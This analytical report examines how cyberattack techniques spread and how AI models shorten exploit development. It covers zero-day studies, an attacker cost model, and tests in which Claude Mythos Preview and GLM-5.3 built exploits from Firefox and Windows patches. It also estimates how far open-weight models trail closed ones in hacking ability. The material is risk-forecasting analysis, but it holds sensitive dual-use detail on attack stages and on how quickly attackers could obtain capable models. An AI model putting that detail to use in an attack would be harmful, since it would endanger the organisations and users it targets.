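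Zero-days allow a clearer comparison of attacks before and after disclosure. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2013) searched the download records of 11 million computers for files that researchers later linked to exploits. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. Attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers in that time. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

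Part of that jump comes from a change in what was counted. The counts before disclosure are downloads, while those afterwards are detections by antivirus software, which by then had signatures for the exploits. Still, Bilge and Dumitraş also saw between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants each day after disclosure. They doubt that attackers repackaging their own files could account for so many, and think it more likely that other malware authors adopted exploits that had been shown to work. In Bass model terms, imitation was close to zero while the exploit was secret, then became possible all at once.

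Public exploit code seems to matter even more than public knowledge of the flaw. Among exploited CVEs, Kenna Security found that those with public code saw almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, there was almost 30 times as much activity. Much of the difference could be a selection effect, because the flaws that get public code may be ones attackers would have targeted more anyway. The same caveat applies to the attack toolkits that Jacobs and colleagues studied.

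The timing is somewhat better evidence. When exploit code came out before the patch, attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came out first. Kenna Security considered whether early code had just helped defenders notice attacks sooner, but detection signatures took longer to appear in those cases. Flaws with exploit code published before a patch may still be unusual in other ways.

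These results are compatible with the unchanged total that Mitra and Ransbotham found. They compared two ways of making a flaw public, while Kenna Security compared flaws that had ready-made code with flaws that didn't.

### Why attackers keep their old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers, who go after large numbers of machines without caring much which ones, have little reason to replace an exploit that still makes them money. A new exploit is expensive to write or buy, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep running.

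In the model, the number of machines still open to an exploit after time t is Nθe^(−λt), where N is the number of machines, θ is the share with the flaw and λ is the rate of patching. If owners patch 90% of the remaining machines every six months, a million open machines become 100,000 after six months and 10,000 after a year. At some point it pays to add a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues derive the best moment as

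T* = (1/δ) ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × N × Δθ].

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from one machine, so C/r is the number of machines whose revenue would cover that cost. Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit opens up, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less if it opens up many new machines. A second flaw in the same version of the same software opens up no new machines, so Δθ is zero, and the attacker should normally use only one exploit per version.

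The formula is better for predicting whether a delay will grow or shrink than for predicting dates, because everything in it is divided by δ, the criminal's discount rate, which is unknown.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, extracted in 2013. They checked whether the second of two attacks on similar machines used the same flaw as the first. For about 800 days after the first attack, the second was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier paper by Allodi and Massacci (2015), estimated that attackers use an exploit for two years before a new one replaces it.

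The one clear exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although the model predicts that they would stop at one. The second exploit was the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. This may be the most relevant result in the paper for AI, because attackers who looked lazy adopted a second exploit as soon as it required so little effort.

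The data could also mean that only a few people can write exploits that work on a mass scale, and the rest have to wait for them. Allodi and colleagues think this is hard to square with underground markets in which many sellers compete, but they could not link attacks to individual attackers, so they can't rule it out. Their simpler regressions explain at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. This matters for forecasting because AI that writes exploits cheaply would help attackers who lack the skill more than attackers who are content with the exploits they have.

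More recent data support at least the finding that old exploits stay in use. Cyentia Institute found that 38% of the exploitation it recorded was aimed at CVEs more than ten years old, and only 6% at CVEs less than a year old. Old techniques can also remain useful. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, rose to 11%. Criminals had long been able to use the telephone, and Kutscher attributes the shift to automated defences getting better at stopping phishing emails.

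In the invented case above, half of the groups have the exploit after 7.7 months. If owners patch 90% of the remaining vulnerable machines every six months, only about 5% of the original targets are left by then. A group that has to pay for its own exploit would probably not bother, so an expensive exploit has to spread early if it is going to spread at all. A group that gets the exploit free in a toolkit might as well try it, which would explain why ten-year-old flaws still attract so much traffic.

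### SharePoint and React2Shell

Two cases from 2025 with named groups give some idea of how fast a method can spread. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant saw at least two clusters (activity that investigators think comes from one actor) exploit a pair of flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, before patches came out in late July, and three more afterwards. At least one of the five was after money and used the flaws to deploy ransomware. That spring, several clusters had exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before it was patched, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups did so afterwards.

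Attacks spread faster with React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build their pages. The flaw and its patch became public on 3 December 2025. Amazon's security team reported that several China-linked groups tried to exploit it within hours. Within nine days, Google had described at least five clusters of attackers using it, as well as criminals who were installing cryptocurrency miners.

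About five clusters were identified in each case, but the SharePoint count covers the rest of 2025 and the React2Shell count covers nine days. React2Shell was easy to exploit because it needed no password, worked against common default settings, and affected software on a great many public websites. It also shows that several attackers can be using a flaw within a week or two even if it did not start as a zero-day.

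Neither case reaches the example threshold of ten unconnected groups on these counts, but the low counts probably reflect the limits of investigation more than the number of attackers. Mandiant mainly sees attacks on organisations that hire it, and people who run the same public exploit against thousands of websites leave little evidence to tell them apart. Counts of groups are therefore minimums, and they fall further below the true number as a method becomes more common.

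An exploit can do a lot of damage even when few attackers use it. Mandiant attributes the 2025 attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, a business program, to a single suspected cluster of attackers. The attackers were exploiting the flaw by August and sent extortion emails in September.

### Why double extortion spread and Spectre didn't

Techniques have no patch date to count from, so their spread is harder to time. Double extortion is probably the clearest example of one that spread. Attackers copy a victim's files before locking them, then also threaten to publish them. This puts pressure even on victims with good backups, against whom ordinary ransomware didn't work well.

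The Maze group made the technique famous in November 2019, when it published files stolen from the security-guard company Allied Universal. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups for victims, reported threats to publish stolen data in about half of its cases in the third quarter of 2020 and 70% in the fourth. The technique therefore took eight to ten months to go from its first well-known case to about half of Coveware's cases. The share of groups using it could have been higher or lower, since a few large groups account for many of the cases. By 2025 the technique was so ordinary that Mandiant was describing how groups had moved beyond it to destroying backups.

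There is still no well-documented criminal campaign that relied on Spectre or Rowhammer, although both methods work and have led to years of further research. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, which could make almost all modern processors leak data from memory that a program should not be able to read. Rowhammer dates from 2014, when researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows. In 2015 Google researchers used the effect to take control of a computer from an ordinary user account.

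Double extortion and Spectre differ partly in how easily attackers can make money from them. Double extortion gave ransomware groups a second way to make a victim pay, and it required nothing new because they were already inside the network. Spectre gives an attacker fragments of memory, which may not contain a password.

Reliability also affects how widely a method spreads. Copying files works on every network, but Spectre depends on the processor and the exact software running on it, and Rowhammer depends on the memory chips. A criminal attacking a thousand slightly different machines has little use for an attack that needs adjusting for each one. This fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that mass attackers prefer flaws for which a reliable exploit is easy to build.

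Double extortion was also easy to copy. The groups advertised it on the websites where they published stolen files, so every rival could see how it was done and that victims paid. Packaging matters for exploits too, and a group can now benefit from an exploit without ever having seen it, because another group can break in and hand over the access. Help Net Security reports that such handovers occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

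The main obstacle to the spread of Spectre and Rowhammer was probably that criminals had easier methods. Both generally require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine first. Someone who can do that can usually just take the passwords saved in the browser, or use an ordinary operating system flaw to gain more control. In the work-averse model, the new methods took a lot of work and opened up few machines that the old ones didn't.

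Both cases call for caution. Spectre leaves almost no trace in ordinary logs, so a spy agency could have used it unnoticed. Widespread criminal use would be harder to miss, because one of the criminals would eventually leave the tool behind.

So an impressive first demonstration of autonomous hacking is a poor guide to how fast it will spread. Most attackers will ignore an AI agent that can do something remarkable if it costs more than stolen passwords and works less often. An agent that does familiar things slightly more cheaply, and that anyone can run, may spread within months.

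### Exploits that never become public

Widespread use does not always follow public exploit code, so the code's release date, though easy to establish, can't always show when a method spread. According to *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026), a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Of all the 2025 vulnerabilities known to have been used in ransomware attacks, 56.4% were discovered through zero-day attacks.

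The number of flaws involved is small. Condon doesn't give it, but a share of 56.4% requires a total of at least 39, so a third of that total would be at least 13. The groups behind those attacks had either written the exploits themselves or got them privately, and some of the exploits apparently stayed private after the attacks became known.

VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 public exploits for over 10,000 of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers, although much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code that often didn't work or was fake. Attackers had used only 1% of the year's CVEs by the end of December. A forecaster who relied on public exploit code would count thousands of flaws that nobody attacked and miss some that ransomware groups were using.

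Secrecy also limits the Bass model. Appliance makers want their customers to tell the neighbours, but a ransomware group makes more money from a private exploit if its rivals don't have it and defenders don't know about it. The group therefore keeps q low by keeping the exploit secret. The exploit may stay with one or two groups until a patch makes it worthless, and it is then recorded as a method that was used early and never spread.

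## Which parts of an attack does AI make faster?

A group that cannot copy or buy an exploit has to build its own, and until recently few groups had the skill. AI models can now turn some published fixes into working exploits within hours. But an exploit is only part of an attack. Between a published fix and a successful mass attack, attackers have to:

1. understand the flaw that the fix repairs
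2. build an exploit for it
3. find targets that still have the flaw
4. deliver the exploit to them
5. stay undetected for as long as the rest of the attack takes
6. profit, usually by stealing money or secrets or by demanding a ransom

The best tests of AI measure how fast models can understand flaws and build exploits. There is much less evidence about the rest.

### Understanding the flaw

Comparing a program's code before and after a fix shows what changed, which points to the flaw. This used to be slow work for specialists. In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities after reading their public descriptions. Newer models succeed against much harder targets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, an engine that runs JavaScript, the programming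 language of web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on it, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*.

An agent can sometimes write an exploit without seeing the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. In a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, he describes doing this for one flaw before its patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This is one person's experience with one flaw, but if it is typical, the patch date is too late a starting point for measuring how fast attackers can work.

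### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude models could build exploits from published fixes. The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

The first part of the study used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the models received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the change. They had no internet access and no report from the person who had found the flaw. A model first had to trigger the flaw, which meant crashing the old version but not the new one. It then had to build an exploit that could read a secret file that ordinary JavaScript can't read.

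The second part used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program and Microsoft's short public notes. Here, a full exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The flaws were all newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised exploits for them.

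| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger them | 12 minutes for the first, about 3 hours for all | 31 minutes for the first, under 6 hours for all |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time to build them | under 1 hour for the first, about 12 hours for all | – |
| Cost | – | $2,200 to trigger the flaws, $15,700 for the exploits |
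| Flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Full exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Firefox users waited a median of 19 days for these fixes after Mozilla added them to its public code, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had exploits ready more than two weeks before most of the fixes shipped.

Opus 4.8, which was already on general release, triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but could rarely turn them into exploits. The models seem to have become good at understanding flaws before they became good at building exploits. Epoch AI reached a similar view from public benchmarks, judging Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly on tests of building exploits. It was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

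The Windows results also suggest that AI will make more flaws worth attacking. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. It built a full exploit for at least one flaw rated "unlikely". If attackers get similar results, a larger share of vulnerabilities will be attacked.

However, neither set of exploits would be enough to break into an organisation. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in first. The times also understate how long the work typically takes, because each is the fastest of three attempts and the Windows times leave out about two hours spent preparing files.

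Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. This goes further than their results. Mythos Preview failed to build a full exploit for 23 of the 39 fixes, and its eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. No novice took part, and Anthropic's own security researchers built the test setup. However, the setup was simple and each Firefox attempt had a fixed budget, so a determined attacker with a larger budget might well have succeeded more often.

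They also contrast these hours with the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry, but that is a poor comparison because WannaCry used a leaked exploit that nobody had to work out from the patch. Mandiant's 2020 finding that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit is more relevant. But even that figure probably measures the time until an attack, which can be much longer than the time it takes to build an exploit.

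### Epoch AI's test on unshipped fixes

The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, against a complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models for hacking.

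Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them, and labels them as ordinary improvements. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that GLM-5.3 received a Firefox version, a few simple tools and all information public on the version's release day. The model was instructed at the start to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. It then worked without help, recognising which changes were security fixes and choosing which flaws to exploit.

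The result was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page. In practice the file could contain saved passwords. This is much closer to a usable attack than the exploits in Anthropic's study. The fastest attempt took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That price leaves out most of what the researchers spent. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment, and only about $6,000 of that went to the six successful attacks. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of the same preparation, but only once, and could then share or sell the finished setup.

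The successes against the six versions are not independent, because the versions came out within about six weeks. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, so published fixes alone were not enough to build them. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 found this flaw by itself in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder.

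GLM-5.3 also failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though the researchers spent about another $100,000 on computing. They warn against treating this as evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Still, anyone generalising from Firefox to other software has to explain why the same setup didn't work on Chrome.

People clearly contributed less here than they had a few months before. In May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and a comparable OpenAI model still needed people to direct the work and check the results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI's task was easier to automate fully because a model can check its own progress by testing whether the page reads the file. An attacker has no such test for whether a company's security team has noticed something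 odd.

### From exploit to profit

Finding internet-connected servers to attack was often quick before AI, because commercial services already scan for them and list the software they run. AI can save attackers time mainly by connecting this step to the others. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print management program, in which AI agents built exploits, obtained a target list from a scanning service and broke into a first victim within four hours. *Agents Gone Wild*, by the security company GreyNoise, reports that 11 organisations were compromised within 26 seconds.

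PaperCut shows how fast delivery can be when a vulnerable server accepts connections from anyone. Epoch AI's web page does nothing until someone opens it, so an attacker would have to attract visitors. As Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, the researchers ran the page in an offline sandbox, so they did not have to do this. The test measures the time needed to make the page but not the time needed to reach a thousand victims.

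A group with a working exploit can still fail at other steps, such as delivery. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a mass campaign, but that their own errors had probably interfered with it.

There is little evidence that AI shortens the time attackers need to spend hiding. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents on cyber ranges, and Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of the hardest in three of ten attempts. But when AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it had not yet tested agents on ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. An agent that gets through an unguarded network in hours might set off an alarm within minutes if the network were monitored. Speed can make detection more likely, because ordinary users don't make hundreds of connections in a few seconds.

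The clearest results on profiting from an attack concern smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic built a benchmark from 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal. Epoch AI cites a report that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested. Exploiting these contracts moves the money, so the attacker has almost nothing left to do. Most crimes require a separate step to make money, as in the Oracle attacks, where extortion came later.

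### How much time does a faster exploit save?

The effect of AI on a whole attack depends on how much of the time went into building the exploit. The stage lengths in this example are invented:

| Stage | Days before AI | If AI speeds up only exploit-building | If every stage up to delivery takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the flaw | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Building an exploit | 20 | 1 | 1 |
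| Finding targets | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Delivery | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Staying undetected | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Profiting | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **45** | **26** | **19** |

Building the exploit becomes 20 times faster, but the whole attack becomes only 1.7 times faster. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the stage that got faster, and s is how many times faster that stage became. With f = 20/45 and s = 20, the overall speed-up is 1.73. The other work still takes 25 days, so building exploits even faster could save at most one more day.

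Time-to-exploit would fall by a larger percentage than the total time, because it covers only the period up to the first known attack. If that attack comes at the end of the delivery stage, time-to-exploit falls from 30 days to 11, or by 63%, while the time to a profitable attack falls by 42%. A forecaster who applied the 63% to the whole attack would predict the harm too early.

These savings also assume that the group would have built its own exploit. A group that would have waited two days for public exploit code, the median that Householder and colleagues found, takes 26 days instead of 27. A group that had no way to build, buy or copy an exploit could never have completed the attack without AI, but can now do it in 26 days. This last case probably matters most for diffusion. In the Bass model, it increases both the number of groups that start on their own and the number of eventual adopters.

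The other stages can take less than 25 days. Criminals took 10 to 18 days to start a mass campaign with EternalBlue, an exploit that came ready to use, but in the PaperCut campaign everything up to the first break-in took a few hours.

### What would shorten the other stages

Finding vulnerable internet-facing servers is already fast, so AI can save little time there. No public list shows which phones, browsers and machines deep inside a company's network have the flaw, so an agent would have to discover them as it goes. Delivery will get faster if exploits work the first time on machines that differ from the test machine, or if agents can repair a failed exploit on the spot. An attack that needs someone to open a page still has to wait for them to do so.

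Attackers could spend less time hiding if agents learned to behave more like ordinary users. Tests on monitored networks would show whether agents can do this. Attackers could also spend less time hiding if they finished before defenders could respond, which depends as much on the defenders' response time as on the model. If a security team needs six hours to react, attackers who finish in three hardly need to hide. Attackers already seem to be working on speed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a framework that analyses patches and builds exploits from them. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the framework also launches the attacks without a person's involvement.

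Profiting from an attack is the hardest stage to speed up because much of the delay comes from the victim. A company hit by ransomware has to discover the damage, decide whether to pay and find the money. Agents could let one group negotiate with a hundred companies at once, which would raise its income and the total harm, but each company might take as long to pay as before.

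## How long until other attackers can use a model as capable?

A model that can build exploits within hours helps only attackers who have access to it. The strongest hacking models so far have been closed, meaning their developers run them on their own servers and can watch for misuse and turn customers away. Attackers without access have to wait for an adequate substitute, which is any model good enough for their planned attack, however they get it.

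Researchers have mostly measured one part of this wait, the open-weight lag. This is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. For hacking, most estimates from 2026 range from four to seven months. But some tests show no lag, and on others the open models have yet to catch up. Attackers also have several ways to get a capable model without waiting for open weights.

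### How AISI measures the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. AISI runs the same tests on open and closed models, matches each open model to the closed model with the closest results, and counts the months between their release dates.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 are meant for a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

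AISI also uses cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and makes ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

The July comparison covered two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro:

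| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

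AISI sums up these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but that estimate doesn't really fit the last row. V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on that test is therefore longer than seven months, by an unknown amount.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives that figure when discussing the short tasks, so the fairest comparison is probably with the current 4 to 5 months on those tasks. That would be a bigger drop than the headline suggests, although it rests on only two recent models.

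AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. An attacker might fix the planning problem with a better attack framework, but probably not the lack of skill.

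The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length range attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who needs only late-2025 ability can therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

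AISI thinks its estimate slightly understates what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A bigger problem for forecasting is that every closed model in the table came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July result shows how quickly open models caught up with the winter's closed models, but AISI warns against using it to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

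### What the American tests add

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with a different set of benchmarks. It combines the results using an approach based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

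A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. With 400 more points of ability, its odds are ten to one, or 91%. The same improvement would raise a 5% chance on a harder task to about 34%.

On this scale, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI found the same lag on its short tasks, which gives the estimate some support because the tests were different. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about two months closer to the leading models in hacking than overall.

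GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives two results that lead to very different lags:

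- Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later released them. On this measure the lag is under four months.
- On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 cases. The leading US models managed it in 20 cases on average. On this measure Kimi K3 hadn't caught up at all.

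One success in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a 10% chance per attempt, Kimi K3 would have a 61% chance of at least one success in nine attempts (1 − 0.9⁹), about the same as one attempt with a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved the same range in six of ten. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is true on The Last Ones because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

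### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to be a serious candidate for matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify delaying the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, which puts the release at about 28 August.

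In its assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|
| 14 August: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
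| About 28 August: weights become public | 143 |
| 17 September: CAISI's assessment | 163 |
| 29 September: Anthropic's assessment | 175 |

An attacker who wanted to run the model privately had to wait 143 days. The two assessments came later because testing takes time, so counting to either one would overstate the wait by three to five weeks.

All of these figures assume that GLM-5.3 was in fact as capable as Mythos Preview, which depends on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model:

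| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Has GLM-5.3 caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Yes, on the day of its announcement |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% | Nearly |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | No |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | No |

The second row compares Z.ai's figure for its own model with CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, so the three-point difference means little. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on this benchmark in one report and at 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

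The CyberGym result probably overstates GLM-5.3's ability, because Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. The model did worse in longer attacks. When the security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

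GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up first in finding flaws and then almost caught up in building exploits, while remaining clearly behind in long attacks. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same order. So forecasters should expect a longer lag before attackers have a model that can carry out a whole intrusion than before they have one that can find flaws.

GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score. SemiAnalysis notes that both use the same base model, so all of the improvement came from further training. Training a base model is the slow and expensive part of building an AI system, so an open-weight developer that is months behind may be able to close much of the gap in hacking without training a new one. Anyone else with the weights, enough computing power and skilled staff could in principle train a model further in the same way.

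### Counting from the release or from today

In October, Barry estimated in an Epoch AI analysis that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by 6 to 7 months. That isn't directly comparable with AISI's range, though it seems to fall at the upper end. AISI measures the time between the closed and open-weight releases, while Epoch AI counts back from the day of its analysis to when closed models first had the same score.

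Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April. The weights were released at the end of August, only about five months after those dates, so the lag to release is well within AISI's range.

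On this index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview, which scores 165. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so five points may not be much of a difference. Still, the index provides no evidence that a full equivalent arrived in August.

The gap between closed and open-weight models grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from 64 days earlier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

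The size of the drop affects how long an attacker must wait for a particular ability. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every two months and matches the best closed model from four months earlier. An ability first shown exactly four months before a release reaches open models in four months. One first shown a day later arrives with the next release, after almost six months. The average wait is five months, even though each open model is only four months behind when it is released.

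Estimates of general ability can't replace measurements of hacking ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026, and Raschka's figures for individual models mostly run from two to six months. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when it came out, but it built no full exploits on ExploitBench. The general lag has fallen to two months with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag in hacking may or may not be shorter too. Private models complicate all these estimates, because a laboratory may have reached the same level long before releasing a model.

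### What six months are worth

The same lag means a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this speed by the length of the tasks that models can do alone. Each short task has an estimated completion time for a human expert, and AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. AISI then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

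In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

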